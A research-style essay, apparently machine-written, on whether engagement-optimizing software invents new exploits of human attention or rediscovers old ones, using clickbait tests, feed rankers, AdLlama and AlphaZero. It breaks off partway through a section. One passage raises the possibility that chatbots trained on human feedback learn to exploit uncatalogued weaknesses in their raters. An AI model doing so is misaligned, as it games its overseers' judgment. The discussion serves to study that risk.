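# When Is an Exploit of Human Attention New, and When Has Optimization Only Rediscovered It?

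## What is an attention exploit, and how can software find one?

An attention exploit captures people's attention or steers their choices by using a predictable human weakness rather than the worth of what is offered. A familiar example from before the internet is the slot machine, whose unpredictable payouts keep people playing even though the average player loses.

Much of what people now read, watch and buy reaches them through software that tunes itself. The software tries variants, measures a score such as clicks or minutes watched, and keeps whatever scores higher. This process, called an optimizer, can run without anyone understanding why people respond as they do, so it might find an exploit that nobody designed. The exploit might even be outside the known repertoire, meaning the techniques that human persuaders, entertainers and advertisers had used or described before a given date.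 Whether that has ever happened is hard to determine, and the answer depends on what counts as an exploit and how the search works.

### Exploits and things people want

A good film holds an audience for three hours without exploiting anyone, so captured attention alone doesn't show exploitation. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) illustrate the difficulty with a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has emptied. The guest may love chips or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl.

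Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one automatically. The forward-looking self weighs each item against whatever else the user could be doing, and the model treats its preferences as the person's real ones. Suppose that after each item the forward-looking self wants to continue with probability q, and the impulsive self takes over with probability p. On average, the user then sees 1/(1−q) wanted items, and then p/(1−p) more after having had enough.

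Suppose q is 0.9, so the user wants ten items. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the tail from one item to nine. The session grows from 11 items to 19, and the user gains nothing from the extra eight. If each wanted item is worth 2 and every item subtracts 1 for lost time, the net value of the visit falls from 9 to 1. At p = 0.95 it is −9, and the forward-looking self stops visiting. A company that measured only session length would have counted the rise in p from 0.5 to 0.9 as an improvement. Longer sessions can be an improvement, because a higher q also lengthens them and leaves users better off.

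There is also empirical evidence that what people engage with can differ from what they want on reflection. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter in February 2023. For 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets selected by the platform's ranking and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They asked the users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it. The selected tweets expressed more anger and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.47 and 0.24 standard deviations in the 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues). Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected. Survey answers are an imperfect guide to what people want on reflection, since some people will give the respectable answer, but they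 provide a second measurement to compare with clicks.

The definition of an attention exploit used here leaves open who or what produced it, unlike a common definition that requires a designer. *Defining and Identifying Attention Capture Deceptive Designs in Digital Interfaces* (Monge Roffarello, Lukoff and De Russis, 2023) reviewed 43 papers and identified eleven "attention capture damaging patterns", including infinite scroll. It defines a damaging pattern as something a designer uses to exploit psychological vulnerabilities, which would exclude a trick that software found and nobody chose. California's legal definition of a manipulative interface, quoted in *Pay Attention* (Michel and Gandon, 2024), is based on the interface's effect and treats the company's intent as relevant but not decisive. Studying where exploits come from requires a definition based on effect, because one that requires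 a designer assumes the answer.

### How the search works

The simplest search is an A/B test, a randomized trial of two or more versions. Suppose an editor has written two headlines for one article, "Bus routes change on Monday" and "Is your street losing its bus?" Software shows each to 10,000 randomly chosen visitors. The first draws 150 clicks (1.5%) and the second 195 (1.95%). If the two were equally attractive, chance would produce a gap at least that wide in about 1.5% of such tests, so the editor publishes the second. But the click counts don't show whether it won because it told readers what was at stake, or whether the article names only three streets and nearly everyone who clicked left annoyed.

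Upworthy, an American publisher, ran tests like this on its articles, and Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021), in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, assembled the results: 32,487 tests between January 2013 and April 2015, with about 538 million showings and a click on roughly 1.5% of them. The process was only partly automatic. Staff wrote the headlines, watched the clicks on a dashboard, decided when to stop, and sometimes published a version other than the top scorer. If no version satisfied them, they wrote new ones and tested again. (A caching fault probably spoiled the randomization between June 2013 and January 2014, so tests from those months are weaker evidence.)

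An A/B test keeps showing the weaker headline to its full share of visitors until someone stops it. A bandit algorithm, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, shifts traffic toward headlines that seem to perform better as evidence comes in. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) describe the steps for news in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. For each visitor, the algorithm picks an article, receives a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, and updates its estimate. It gets no information about articles it did not show, so it must occasionally show one that looks inferior. One rule shows the current leader on most visits and a random article on a small fixed fraction. Another adds a margin for uncertainty to each article's estimated click rate and shows the article with the highest total, which gives barely tested articles a chance.

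Li and colleagues also gave their bandit information about each visitor, so the leading article could differ from reader to reader. On a Yahoo front-page dataset of over 33 million events, their method drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit without that information. Bandits are still used, now at much larger scale. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes one that chooses the preview images for videos on a major platform.

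A social media feed poses a different problem, because the user has never seen most of the posts it could show. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a guide from the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that platforms gather candidate posts, score them, and then assemble the feed with adjustments for variety and advertising. It describes the core of scoring as engagement prediction, in which a model estimates how likely the user is to like, share or reply to a post. The score is typically a weighted average of such signals. The software searches by repeating this process, using people's reactions to the posts they see as training data for the next round of predictions.

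What a ranking system promotes depends on the score it optimizes and how that score weights each predicted reaction. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, then switched to expected watch time after clickbait thumbnails had spread widely. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X profess with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts the users followed tended to match their values (an average rank correlation of 0.30), while the values that the ranking promoted ran slightly against them (−0.15). Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause this mismatch, because people sometimes reply to posts they object to, and X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. They have not tested that mechanism causally, their personal engagement data come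 from only 149 participants, and in a replication the second correlation was slightly positive for Republicans.

X's system could favour such posts without anyone at X having written a rule to do so. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the version X announced in January 2026 ranks by predicted engagement without hand-engineered features. Michel and Gandon caution that this sort of system finds features of content that predict attention, rather than "negativity bias", a description a psychologist might add afterwards.

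Reinforcement learning extends the search over time. The software observes a state, takes an action, and later receives a reward. Training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives YouTube as its clearest public example. The state s is a list of numbers summarizing what the user has watched, and the action a is one video from a catalogue of about a million. The probability of choosing a video is proportional to exp(s·v/T), where v is a list of numbers representing that video. The software is more likely to choose a video when the two lists match well, and T sets how strongly it favors the best matches. The main measure was time spent watching. Facebook applied the reinforcement-learning platform described in *Horizon* (2018) to notifications.

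A reward can also depend on what a user does days later. *SaFRO* (2026) reports tests of a reinforcement-learning method for search on Kuaishou, a short-video app with over 400 million daily users. One of the outcomes was whether a simulated user would return the next day. Software trained on such a reward can learn to forgo an immediate click if that makes the user more likely to come back.

### Selecting and generating

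The systems described so far are selectors, which choose only among items that people made. A selector could still find a new choice for a particular person, a new sequence, or a new moment to interrupt someone. A catalogue of a million videos contains about 10¹⁸ ordered triples, and no television scheduler ever tried more than a tiny fraction of that many sequences. A generator writes or draws the items itself, so it could also find new content.

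Meta's AdLlama is a generator. It rewrites advertisers' text, and Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, explain how Meta trained it. They took past ads that differed only in their wording and trained a second model to predict which wording would draw more clicks. That second model is a surrogate: it stands in for people while the optimizer trains. The language model then wrote text, the surrogate scored it, and training pushed towards

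predicted appeal − β × (distance from the earlier model) − α × (length).

The length penalty counters the model's tendency to write ads that are too long. The distance penalty matters more for novelty. It penalizes the model for straying from an earlier version that had learned to imitate curated ads. Human contractors and a larger model had written those ads to instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". The model could in principle write anything, but this penalty discouraged it from departing from techniques that copywriters already know.

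In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers, those given AdLlama got click-through rates 6.7% higher than those given the imitation model (p = 0.03). Advertisers still chose which suggestions to run. Optimizing on clicks therefore produced ads that people clicked more often, but this result fits a new kind of appeal and old appeals used where they work better equally well.

### Where a technique can come from

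A technique can reach a screen in three ways. It may be inherited from older media, as with pulling down a feed to refresh it, which Michel and Gandon compare to a slot machine because each pull may bring something or nothing. A person may have designed it, as with autoplay, which makes viewers decide to stop watching rather than decide to continue. Or search may have found it, meaning that nobody chose the technique and it spread because it scored well.

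These routes overlap. Somebody had to build the refresh gesture, however much it borrowed from the casino. A technique found by search may also be a rediscovery. Michel and Gandon's examples of what recommenders learn to favour are conflict, fear and sexuality, and a newspaper editor in 1900 would already have known that these attract attention. How to tell a rediscovery from a new discovery is a separate question.

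Clickbait shows how hard it can be to assign an exploit to even one route. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* credits online experiments with helping Upworthy and its contemporaries to identify the style, which could mean coming up with it or picking it out from existing ideas. *When curiosity gaps backfire* recounts an early success in which the caption "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family" became "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views. A person wrote the new caption, though tests could have shown Upworthy which of its writers' ideas worked. Other publishers then copied the style, which makes its origin even harder to trace.

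The origin of a trick has practical importance because companies train chatbots in much the way that Meta trained AdLlama. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Jiang and colleagues draw this parallel, treating each click or non-click as a small human rating. Because the score depends on human judgment, an optimizer can find any regular weakness in that judgment.

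If optimizers have only rediscovered known techniques, a company can give its judges a list of those techniques to watch for, and the list will cover most of the danger. But if optimizers have also found new ones, judges may have weaknesses that nobody has catalogued, and a model could come to rely on one. Findings about clicks don't automatically apply to judgments, since a paid rater comparing two answers is more careful than someone scrolling through a feed, but the rater is also looking for tricks that people already know about.

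## What would make an exploit new?

Suppose software that tunes headlines starts producing a kind of headline that draws twice the usual clicks and that nobody on the staff remembers seeing before. Someone might call it new because no earlier example is on record, because nobody at the company chose it, or because it appeared only after the software began to optimize. Any one of these reasons can hold without the others, though people tend to treat them as the same.

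### Three criteria

A technique passes the test of precedent if it lies outside the known repertoire as of a stated date. It passes the test of intent if no person chose it. Choosing the score doesn't count as choosing the technique, so an editor who asks for more clicks has not chosen whatever technique turns out to get them. A technique passes the test of dependence on optimization if it appears when the optimizer runs but not when the same system runs from the same starting material without optimizing. The first test shows whether the technique is new, the second whether a person chose it, and the third how it arose.

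Whether an exploit is new, whether someone intended it, and whether an optimizer produced it are separate questions. Whoever first ended an instalment of a serial in the middle of a crisis did it on purpose, and it was new. An optimizer that starts from plain summary headlines and deletes words one at a time, keeping each deletion that raises clicks, may well end up with headlines that leave out the key fact. Nobody chose that result, and it wouldn't have happened without the search, but it isn't new, because copywriters were withholding facts long before websites existed. A technique can also arise without a designer or an optimizer. If a programming mistake leaves an "unread" badge on an app after the user has read everything, people may keep opening the app to clear it.

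A trick can be new and appear only under optimization even though a person invented it. Suppose a designer thinks of a trick that nobody has used, such as having a chatbot end every answer with an unfinished story, and rewards the chatbot for doing it. In an experiment, the researcher controls the score and can avoid this problem by leaving the trick out of it when testing whether the trick depends on optimization. On a commercial platform, outsiders rarely know what went into the score or who asked for what, so intent needs a separate check.

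Clickbait research has the same confusion over terms. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) reports four rival definitions of the word, based on emergence, intention, effect and perception. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025) includes intention, defining clickbait as a technique that "deliberately" omits information to raise curiosity. On that definition, the word-deleting optimizer never writes clickbait, even if its headlines match a human clickbait writer's word for word. Intention and optimization can also be combined. According to *Clickbait Spoiling via Question Answering and Passage Retrieval* (2022), Upworthy's Peter Koechley claimed in 2012 that the company used data to exploit a known feature of human curiosity. If so, its staff chose the technique and used tests to refine it.

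### New to the finder, or new in history

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden separates two senses of "new". She imagines a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but the girl still had to come up with it herself. Boden calls an idea P-creative (for "psychological") if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. It is also H-creative (for "historical") if, so far as we know, nobody has had it before.

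The test of precedent concerns history, but an idea that is new only to its finder can still reveal something about the finder. Boden mentions AM, a program that explored mathematics and altered its own rules as it went. It reached some ideas that people already knew, although nobody had specifically built those ideas into it. Boden adds that the girl's remark would deserve less credit if an adult had been discussing the topic with her and had mentioned one or more of the key ideas.

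Both senses of "new" are hard to apply to exploits of attention. A bandit algorithm choosing among headlines has click estimates but no earlier ideas, so calling a winner "new to it" is uninformative. A large language model was trained on so much human writing that hardly any known technique can be new to it. New in history is the better standard, but we can judge it only "so far as we know". Poems and theorems survive in print, while market traders, fortune-tellers and door-to-door salesmen mostly left no notes, so a gap in the record is weaker evidence of novelty in persuasion than in poetry.

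Boden's requirement of value also fits badly. She observes that a computer could produce novel combinations of ideas forever, and that people keep only those with an intelligible link between the parts. An optimizer keeps any combination that scores well, so if flattery followed by a countdown timer sells more shoes, that combination stays whether or not anyone can see why it works.

### What patent examiners ask

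Patent examiners in the United States apply two separate tests to decide what is new. Under section 102 of the U.S. Code's *Patentability of Inventions* (2020), an invention fails for lack of novelty if it was already patented, in print, on sale, in public use or otherwise available to the public before the filing date. Under section 103, an invention that differs from everything earlier can still fail if the differences would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Patent law also disregards how an invention arose when deciding whether it is new. A revision note in the U.S. Code (2011) explains that long toil and experimentation count the same as "a flash of genius".

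An exploit can be obvious even if it has no precedent. For example, there may be no record of anyone putting a countdown timer on a birthday greeting. Doing so would then be unprecedented, but any marketer could think of it in an afternoon, and a list of known tricks that included countdown timers would already cover it.

Some patent case law applies closely to optimizers. In *Application of Basil Vivian Aller, Richard Norman Lacey, Reginald Harold Hall* (1955), a US appeals court considered a chemical process that differed from a known one in its temperature (40–80°C instead of 100°C) and acid concentration (25–70% instead of 10%). The court held that where the general conditions are already known, finding the best settings by routine experiment is not inventive. Even a great improvement can be unpatentable unless the applicant proves that the range is "critical". An examiners' manual, the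 USPTO's *Supporting a Rejection Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), collects similar rulings. Automating a manual activity or scaling up an old process is normally not enough. Changing the order of the steps is not enough either, unless the new order has a new or unexpected result. A feed that showed familiar videos in an order no television scheduler had tried would fail on the same grounds, unless the order affected viewers in a way nobody would expect from the videos themselves.

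Under the manual, examiners also may not reject an application mainly on "common knowledge" without evidence in the record. Similarly, someone who claims that advertisers have always known a trick should have to produce an earlier advertisement that uses it.

Still, patent law is of limited use here because it exists to decide who deserves a monopoly. Its rule on routine experiment would exclude nearly everything that an A/B test finds, however harmful. "Ordinary skill" is also hard to define in persuasion, because copywriters, preachers and card sharps all practice it, and what is obvious to one may never occur to another.

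### New to whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make this dependence on the observer explicit. They want to define a system that goes on producing discoveries. The system turns out a sequence of artifacts, which could be aircraft designs, game strategies or headlines. An observer who has seen the artifacts up to time t uses them to predict a later one, the artifact at time T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how far the prediction misses, and E denotes its average over chance. The system is novel to that observer if

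∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T : E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

So wherever the observer stops learning, and whichever future artifact we pick, a still less predictable one comes later. Hughes and colleagues also require that the artifacts be learnable:

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T : E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

An artifact is learnable if seeing more of the history makes it easier to predict. Requiring both novelty and learnability excludes noise. A television showing random static stops being novel once the observer has learned that it is static. If someone keeps switching it to arbitrary new kinds of static, it can keep surprising the observer, but it isn't learnable, because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

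The definition concerns an endless sequence, but a claim about an exploit usually concerns one technique. We can adapt the definition by fixing the observer's knowledge at a date. Suppose we ask an experienced copywriter to predict what a headline optimizer will produce. She assigns a probability of 1/8 to headlines that ask a question and 1/1,024 to some odd form of headline. If we measure loss as −log₂ of the probability, her loss is 3 bits for the question headline and 10 for the odd one. Suppose that after seeing a few examples she raises the probability of the odd form to 1/4, which reduces her loss to 2 bits. The odd form is then a technique that she didn't expect but could learn, which is roughly what "new to her" should mean.

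Whether an exploit counts as new depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues note that an oracle who knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing novel in the strategies a Go program learns, while an average player would find them novel earlier in the program's training than an expert would. The fact that users had never seen anything like an exploit is therefore weak evidence that it is new, since most people don't know how a stage mentalist works either. The right observer would know every human persuasion technique up to the date in question. No such person exists, so researchers have to rely on substitutes such as panels of experts and lists of persuasion techniques.

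Go also offers a reason not to assume that people have already found every simple exploit. Hughes and colleagues cite a search that found ways to beat very strong Go programs, some simple enough for amateurs to learn. The programs had missed these strategies despite enormously long searches of their own. Persuaders have had thousands of years to search, but they may also have missed simple exploits.

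When applied to attention, the formula measures how surprising a technique is but not whether it works, so a baffling headline that nobody clicks can be as novel as one that draws millions. The formula also leaves open what the observer has to predict. Nearly every headline will surprise the copywriter if she has to predict its exact words, but almost none will if she only has to predict whether it appeals to some emotion. Hughes and colleagues insist that the loss be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system. That rule would suit attention too, because anyone who chooses the measure after seeing the results can make an exploit look as new or as old as they like.

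### The problem of level

Boden's definition and the patent tests can both be manipulated by changing how broadly an exploit is described. Any exploit is old if it is described only as an appeal to curiosity, fear or vanity, and new if the description includes the exact words, the person who saw them and the time. Anyone who claims that an exploit is new therefore has to state the level of description. Four levels cover most disputes: the human weakness, the tactic that uses it, the delivery through some medium, and the tuning of timing and settings. A headline that withholds the key fact, such as "This street is about to lose its bus", can be described at each of these levels.

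The weakness is curiosity about a gap in one's knowledge, and no optimizer discovered it. George Loewenstein gave the standard account in a 1994 review, and people presumably had the weakness before he described it. The curiosity is strongest when someone knows part of the answer. In an experiment that *When curiosity gaps backfire* describes, people were most curious about a trivia question when their confidence in their own answer was between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1.

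The tactic is to mention something without saying what it is. Scott explains that definite expressions (such as "this street") lead readers to open a mental file for the thing mentioned but give them little or nothing to put in it, so they click to fill it. In *Click bait*, Blom and Hansen (2015) call this tactic forward-reference. They mapped it in 100,000 headlines from ten Danish news sites and linked its frequent use to commercial pressure.

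But the tactic is older than online news. In *Confessions of an Advertising Man*, Ogilvy (1963) describes a tourism advertisement for Puerto Rico that showed a cello leaning against a chair in an empty room. Readers wondered where the cellist, Casals, had gone, and they read the text to find out. He also recommends breaking up long copy with headings phrased as questions, "to excite curiosity in the next run of copy".

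The European Patent Office's *Generic disclosure and specific examples* gives a sensible rule for how much a precedent like that rules out: an earlier disclosure of copper defeats a later claim to metal in general, but the reverse isn't usually true. By that rule, Ogilvy's cello defeats any claim that software invented holding back a fact to make people read on. It doesn't defeat a narrower claim about doing so with particular words in a headline. Loewenstein's account of curiosity is too general to defeat either claim.

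The narrower claim probably fails too. *Writing Blind*, a blog post, quotes Ogilvy warning against "blind" headlines, which don't say what the product is, because they scored about 20 per cent below average in recall. If the quotation is accurate, advertisers knew the tactic, had measured it and advised against it, because they cared whether readers remembered the advertisement. Optimizing only for clicks could bring such a tactic back, and it would look new to anyone who had read only what copywriters recommend. So when *Linguistic effects on news headline success* credits online experiments with identifying the clickbait style, that can only mean they picked out and refined an existing tactic.

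The old tactic now comes as a link that the reader can follow with one tap. According to *Te Ahorré Un Click*, curiosity can drive people to seek useless or even harmful information, especially when the answer is immediate and takes little effort to get. A tap takes less effort than reading a column of advertising copy, so the new medium may have made the tactic much stronger. The testing also has a precedent. Ogilvy compared two versions of an advertisement by running both in the same newspaper, and found that photographs of destinations brought the airline KLM twice as many coupons as photographs of aircraft.

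The tuning adjusts how much a headline withholds. *When curiosity gaps backfire* analysed 8,977 Upworthy experiments, scoring headlines for concreteness on a scale that gives "tomato" 5 and "idea" 1.62. More concrete headlines drew more clicks in experiments where the average score was below 2.58, while vaguer ones drew more where it was above 3.06. At the vague extreme, the statistical model predicts that making a headline more concrete raises its click rate from 0.86% to 0.91%. At the concrete extreme, it predicts a rate of 1.17% for a vaguer headline and 1.06% for a more concrete one.

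Ogilvy could not have supplied those numbers, so the finding is new at this level. But the trivia experiment had already pointed to a moderate amount of information, and the differences are small. Nothing abrupt happens at 2.58 or 3.06, which only mark where the statistical evidence becomes clear. The case is much like the chemists' temperature range.

A claim that an optimizer has found a new exploit should therefore name a tactic, defined narrowly enough that finding it in an old advertisement would refute the claim. People can learn to recognize a tactic and warn others about it, and a tactic carries over from one headline to the next, while an exact setting may not. A new weakness would be a bigger discovery, since it would mean that psychologists and salesmen had missed a regular human tendency. New delivery or tuning is easy to find, and should count as a new exploit only if people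 respond in a way that the old tactic gives no reason to expect, for instance if withholding slightly more information made readers believe stories they had previously rejected.

Sceptics also have to distinguish between levels of generality. "Appeal to emotion" covers an enormous number of possible moves, and having a name for the category doesn't mean anyone knew a particular move. The American patent manual quotes a similar ruling that disclosing millions of compounds does not make three particular ones obvious.

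### Rediscovery, recall and amplification

Software can come to use an old tactic through rediscovery, recall or amplification. In rediscovery, the optimizer arrives at a known tactic without having been given it, as AM did in mathematics. In recall, a model uses a tactic it learned from human text. A language model asked for headlines that get clicks may withhold the key fact simply because its training text included thousands of headlines that do. In amplification, optimization makes a tactic that was already present more frequent or stronger. If 5% of a model's headlines withheld the key fact before training on clicks and 60% did afterwards, the training amplified the tactic.

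Recall and amplification often occur together. For language models, that combination is the first explanation to rule out, because these models have learned from vast amounts of human data, as Hughes and colleagues note. Meta's AdLlama, for example, had already imitated advertisements that posed questions. If click training then made it write more questions, it would be amplifying something it had learned from people. A selector has no learned text to recall, but it can amplify what creators supply, and the sequences it finds may be rediscoveries.

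Whether an optimizer was "given" a technique is a matter of degree, as it was for the girl and *Macbeth*. The word-deleting optimizer is a less clear case of rediscovery than it looks. It had never seen a headline that withheld anything, but its programmer allowed it only to delete words, so withholding was one of the few techniques it could find. The less the starting material and the permitted changes point towards a technique, the more credit the search deserves for finding it.

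That credit matters because a rediscovery, although it fails the test of precedent, shows that a search can find a working exploit without human help. Such a search might also find one that nobody knew about. Recall provides no such evidence, however well the technique works. Amplification shows that using the technique raises the score, which is reason enough to worry if the technique is harmful and the audience is large.

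## How can a technique be checked against what people already knew?

Anyone who says that software has found a new tactic has to compare it with what people did before. Chess is well suited to this comparison because players have recorded games for five centuries, the games are in searchable databases, and everybody agrees on who won. Chess also has AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules and random settings and trained entirely on games against itself, so any human idea found in it is a rediscovery.

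### Human ideas in a self-taught program

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched the program for more than 100 concepts that chess players use. AlphaZero's neural network turns a position into a long list of numbers and revises the list through 20 layers before suggesting a move. To check for a concept such as "this side still has both its bishops", they trained a probe, a formula that uses a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer to predict whether the concept applies. They trained probes for every layer at many stages of the network's training, using positions from 100,000 human games. If a probe does well on the trained network but badly on the raw board and on a network with random settings, training has made the concept easy to read from the network's numbers.

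Many human concepts passed, and most of them became readable rather suddenly, about 32,000 steps into a training run of a million. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict the network's evaluation of a position from the piece counts alone. By 128,000 steps, the weight on each piece had settled near the standard value taught to beginners, although AlphaZero had never been given those values. Rediscovery is therefore a serious explanation whenever an optimizer finds something that works, even if it had no human examples to copy.

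AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of humans. White has 20 possible first moves. Choosing among them at random gives 4.32 bits of variety, and always making the same move gives zero. As AlphaZero trained, its variety fell from 4.32 bits to 2.86. In recorded human play, variety rose from 0.33 bits between 1400 and 1800, when nearly everyone pushed the king's pawn, to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

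Separate training runs also came to favor different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a much-studied opening, Black has two main replies that many experts now rate as equally good. Two of four runs put about 90% of their weight on one reply, and the other two put more than 85% on the other. Someone who had examined only one run might have concluded that self-play leads to that run's preferred reply, or that it never produces the alternative. A single run of a headline optimizer could mislead in the same way.

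A probe's main limitation is that it can find only what the researcher can already name. Human concepts mostly stopped becoming more readable about halfway through AlphaZero's layers. McGrath and colleagues used an algorithm to break the network's activity into recurring patterns, but they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for another program of grandmaster strength, in which probes for human concepts were up to 85% accurate in the early layers but only 50–65% accurate in the deeper ones. An unexplained pattern might be an idea that no human has had, a familiar idea in an unfamiliar encoding, or part of the routine work of choosing a move.

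### Subtracting the human record

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, began with the program's own choices instead of a list of human concepts. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many continuations and settles on one. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction in the network's numbers that separates the line it chose from lines it rejected. If z⁺ stands for the numbers at some point along the chosen line and z⁻ for the numbers at the same point along a rejected one, they wanted a vector v such that

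v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step. Among the vectors that satisfied this, they preferred sparse ones, which are zero almost everywhere and so rely on few of the network's numbers. A vector of this kind is a candidate concept. It might stand for something that the plan increases, such as the activity of the pieces. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality. They drew their positions from places where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favoured ideas that the program had learned late.

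The method produces many vectors, and some describe a quirk of a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, chosen because it agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students learned much more from the concept's examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of the concept's examples improved the student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 further steps of self-play. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

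The next filter is the one that concerns novelty. Schut and colleagues fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network. For each collection they extracted a set of basic directions, from which the network's picture of those positions can be rebuilt. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games needed 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857, so the program's play seemed to contain something extra. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k human directions, and again from k of AlphaZero's. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

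score(k) = (error using k human directions) − (error using k AlphaZero directions)

If ten human directions leave an error of 0.40 and ten of AlphaZero's leave 0.25, the score at k = 10 is 0.15. A concept was kept only if its score was positive at every k tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test, so out of 10,000 candidates, about 240 would pass the teaching test and 175 would pass both.

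The score is more objective than asking people whether an idea looks new, but it has two weaknesses. First, the candidates came from AlphaZero's play, so AlphaZero's directions should fit them somewhat better even if the ideas were old. Second, a record of games contains only what grandmasters played. A plan they all knew but considered bad would be missing from it and would look new when a program adopted it. An archive of published advertisements has the same gap. Ogilvy advised copywriters against headlines that hide the product, so an archive would hold fewer such headlines the more closely copywriters followed his advice.

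Finally, Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts with four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster tried a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. All four improved, together solving 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from 0 out of 12 to 5 out of 12, while the one who had started best went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

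This is good evidence that the ideas were unfamiliar, since some of the best players alive missed three quarters of the puzzles at the first attempt. It is weaker evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a few hours with AlphaZero's solutions may just have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, and that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty.

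One of the puzzles illustrates this kind of novelty. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back to the grandmaster's square. Several moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, nine points for six by the usual count, and continued developing its pieces. The sacrifice works because the pawn's advance weakened Black's king, and White would be lost without that advance.

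Chess players have long provoked weaknesses and sacrificed queens. The grandmaster was surprised to see one used to prepare the other in a quiet position, and called this "useful" but "not natural". Schut and colleagues say that the concepts often combine familiar ideas in ways that go against human principles. They add that any description in words will resemble something known, because the words come from existing ideas. So even with a nearly complete record, whether a technique counts as new depends on whether we judge its parts, which here were old, or the whole plan, which was apparently new.

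### What chess has and attention lacks

The record of persuasion is far worse than the record of chess. A database of chess games shows every move by both sides and the result. An old advertisement shows what the advertiser did, but usually not whether it worked, and advertisements that failed quickly are the least likely to survive. Much of the best modern evidence, the results of commercial tests, belongs to companies that have no reason to publish it.

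Attention techniques also have no agreed score, whereas a chess move is good if it helps to win, and players and programs can be rated on one scale. A headline can raise clicks but lower the number of people who remember the product, so a tactic may look like a discovery by one measure and a mistake by another. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learned to play the best move against the best reply, while people also exploit an opponent's tiredness or lack of time. Attention exploits rely entirely on the weaknesses of whoever is watching, and there is no perfect play to compare them with.

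Another difficulty is that researchers who study how people get others to comply have never had terms as well defined as those in chess. Two chess players who talk about a pinned pawn mean the same thing, and software can check whether there is one. Kellermann and Cole reviewed the compliance researchers' classifications in 1994 in an article subtitled *Taxonomic Disorder and Strategic Confusion*. According to *ISIS′ grammar of persuasion of hatred*, which applies their scheme to a propaganda magazine, they reduced more than 820 earlier strategies to 64. Even on the shorter list, some strategies are hard to tell apart. In the version printed in the ISIS paper, the example for "Assertion" begins "I want that work finished", and the example for a separate strategy called "I Want" begins "I want to go home".

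Researchers still classify persuasion strategies inconsistently. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), a study of conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity, started with 45 strategies and merged them into 41 because annotators had trouble telling some of them apart. It found that threats, pressure, urgency and scarcity together made up only 0.2% of the persuaders' turns. But it counted making people feel guilty under "Norms / Morality / Values", the most common category at 12.6%. Counting guilt as pressure would have made the same conversations look more coercive. *Domain-independent deception* calls another team's taxonomy "orthogonal" to its own because the two define persuasion differently, but still borrows that team's strategies.

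### Why a fixed list can't register a new technique

The usual way to identify a persuader's tactics is to sort each message under a heading from one of these lists. Such a closed taxonomy is reasonable for counting tactics but useless for testing novelty, because a message that uses an unlisted tactic ends up under the closest heading.

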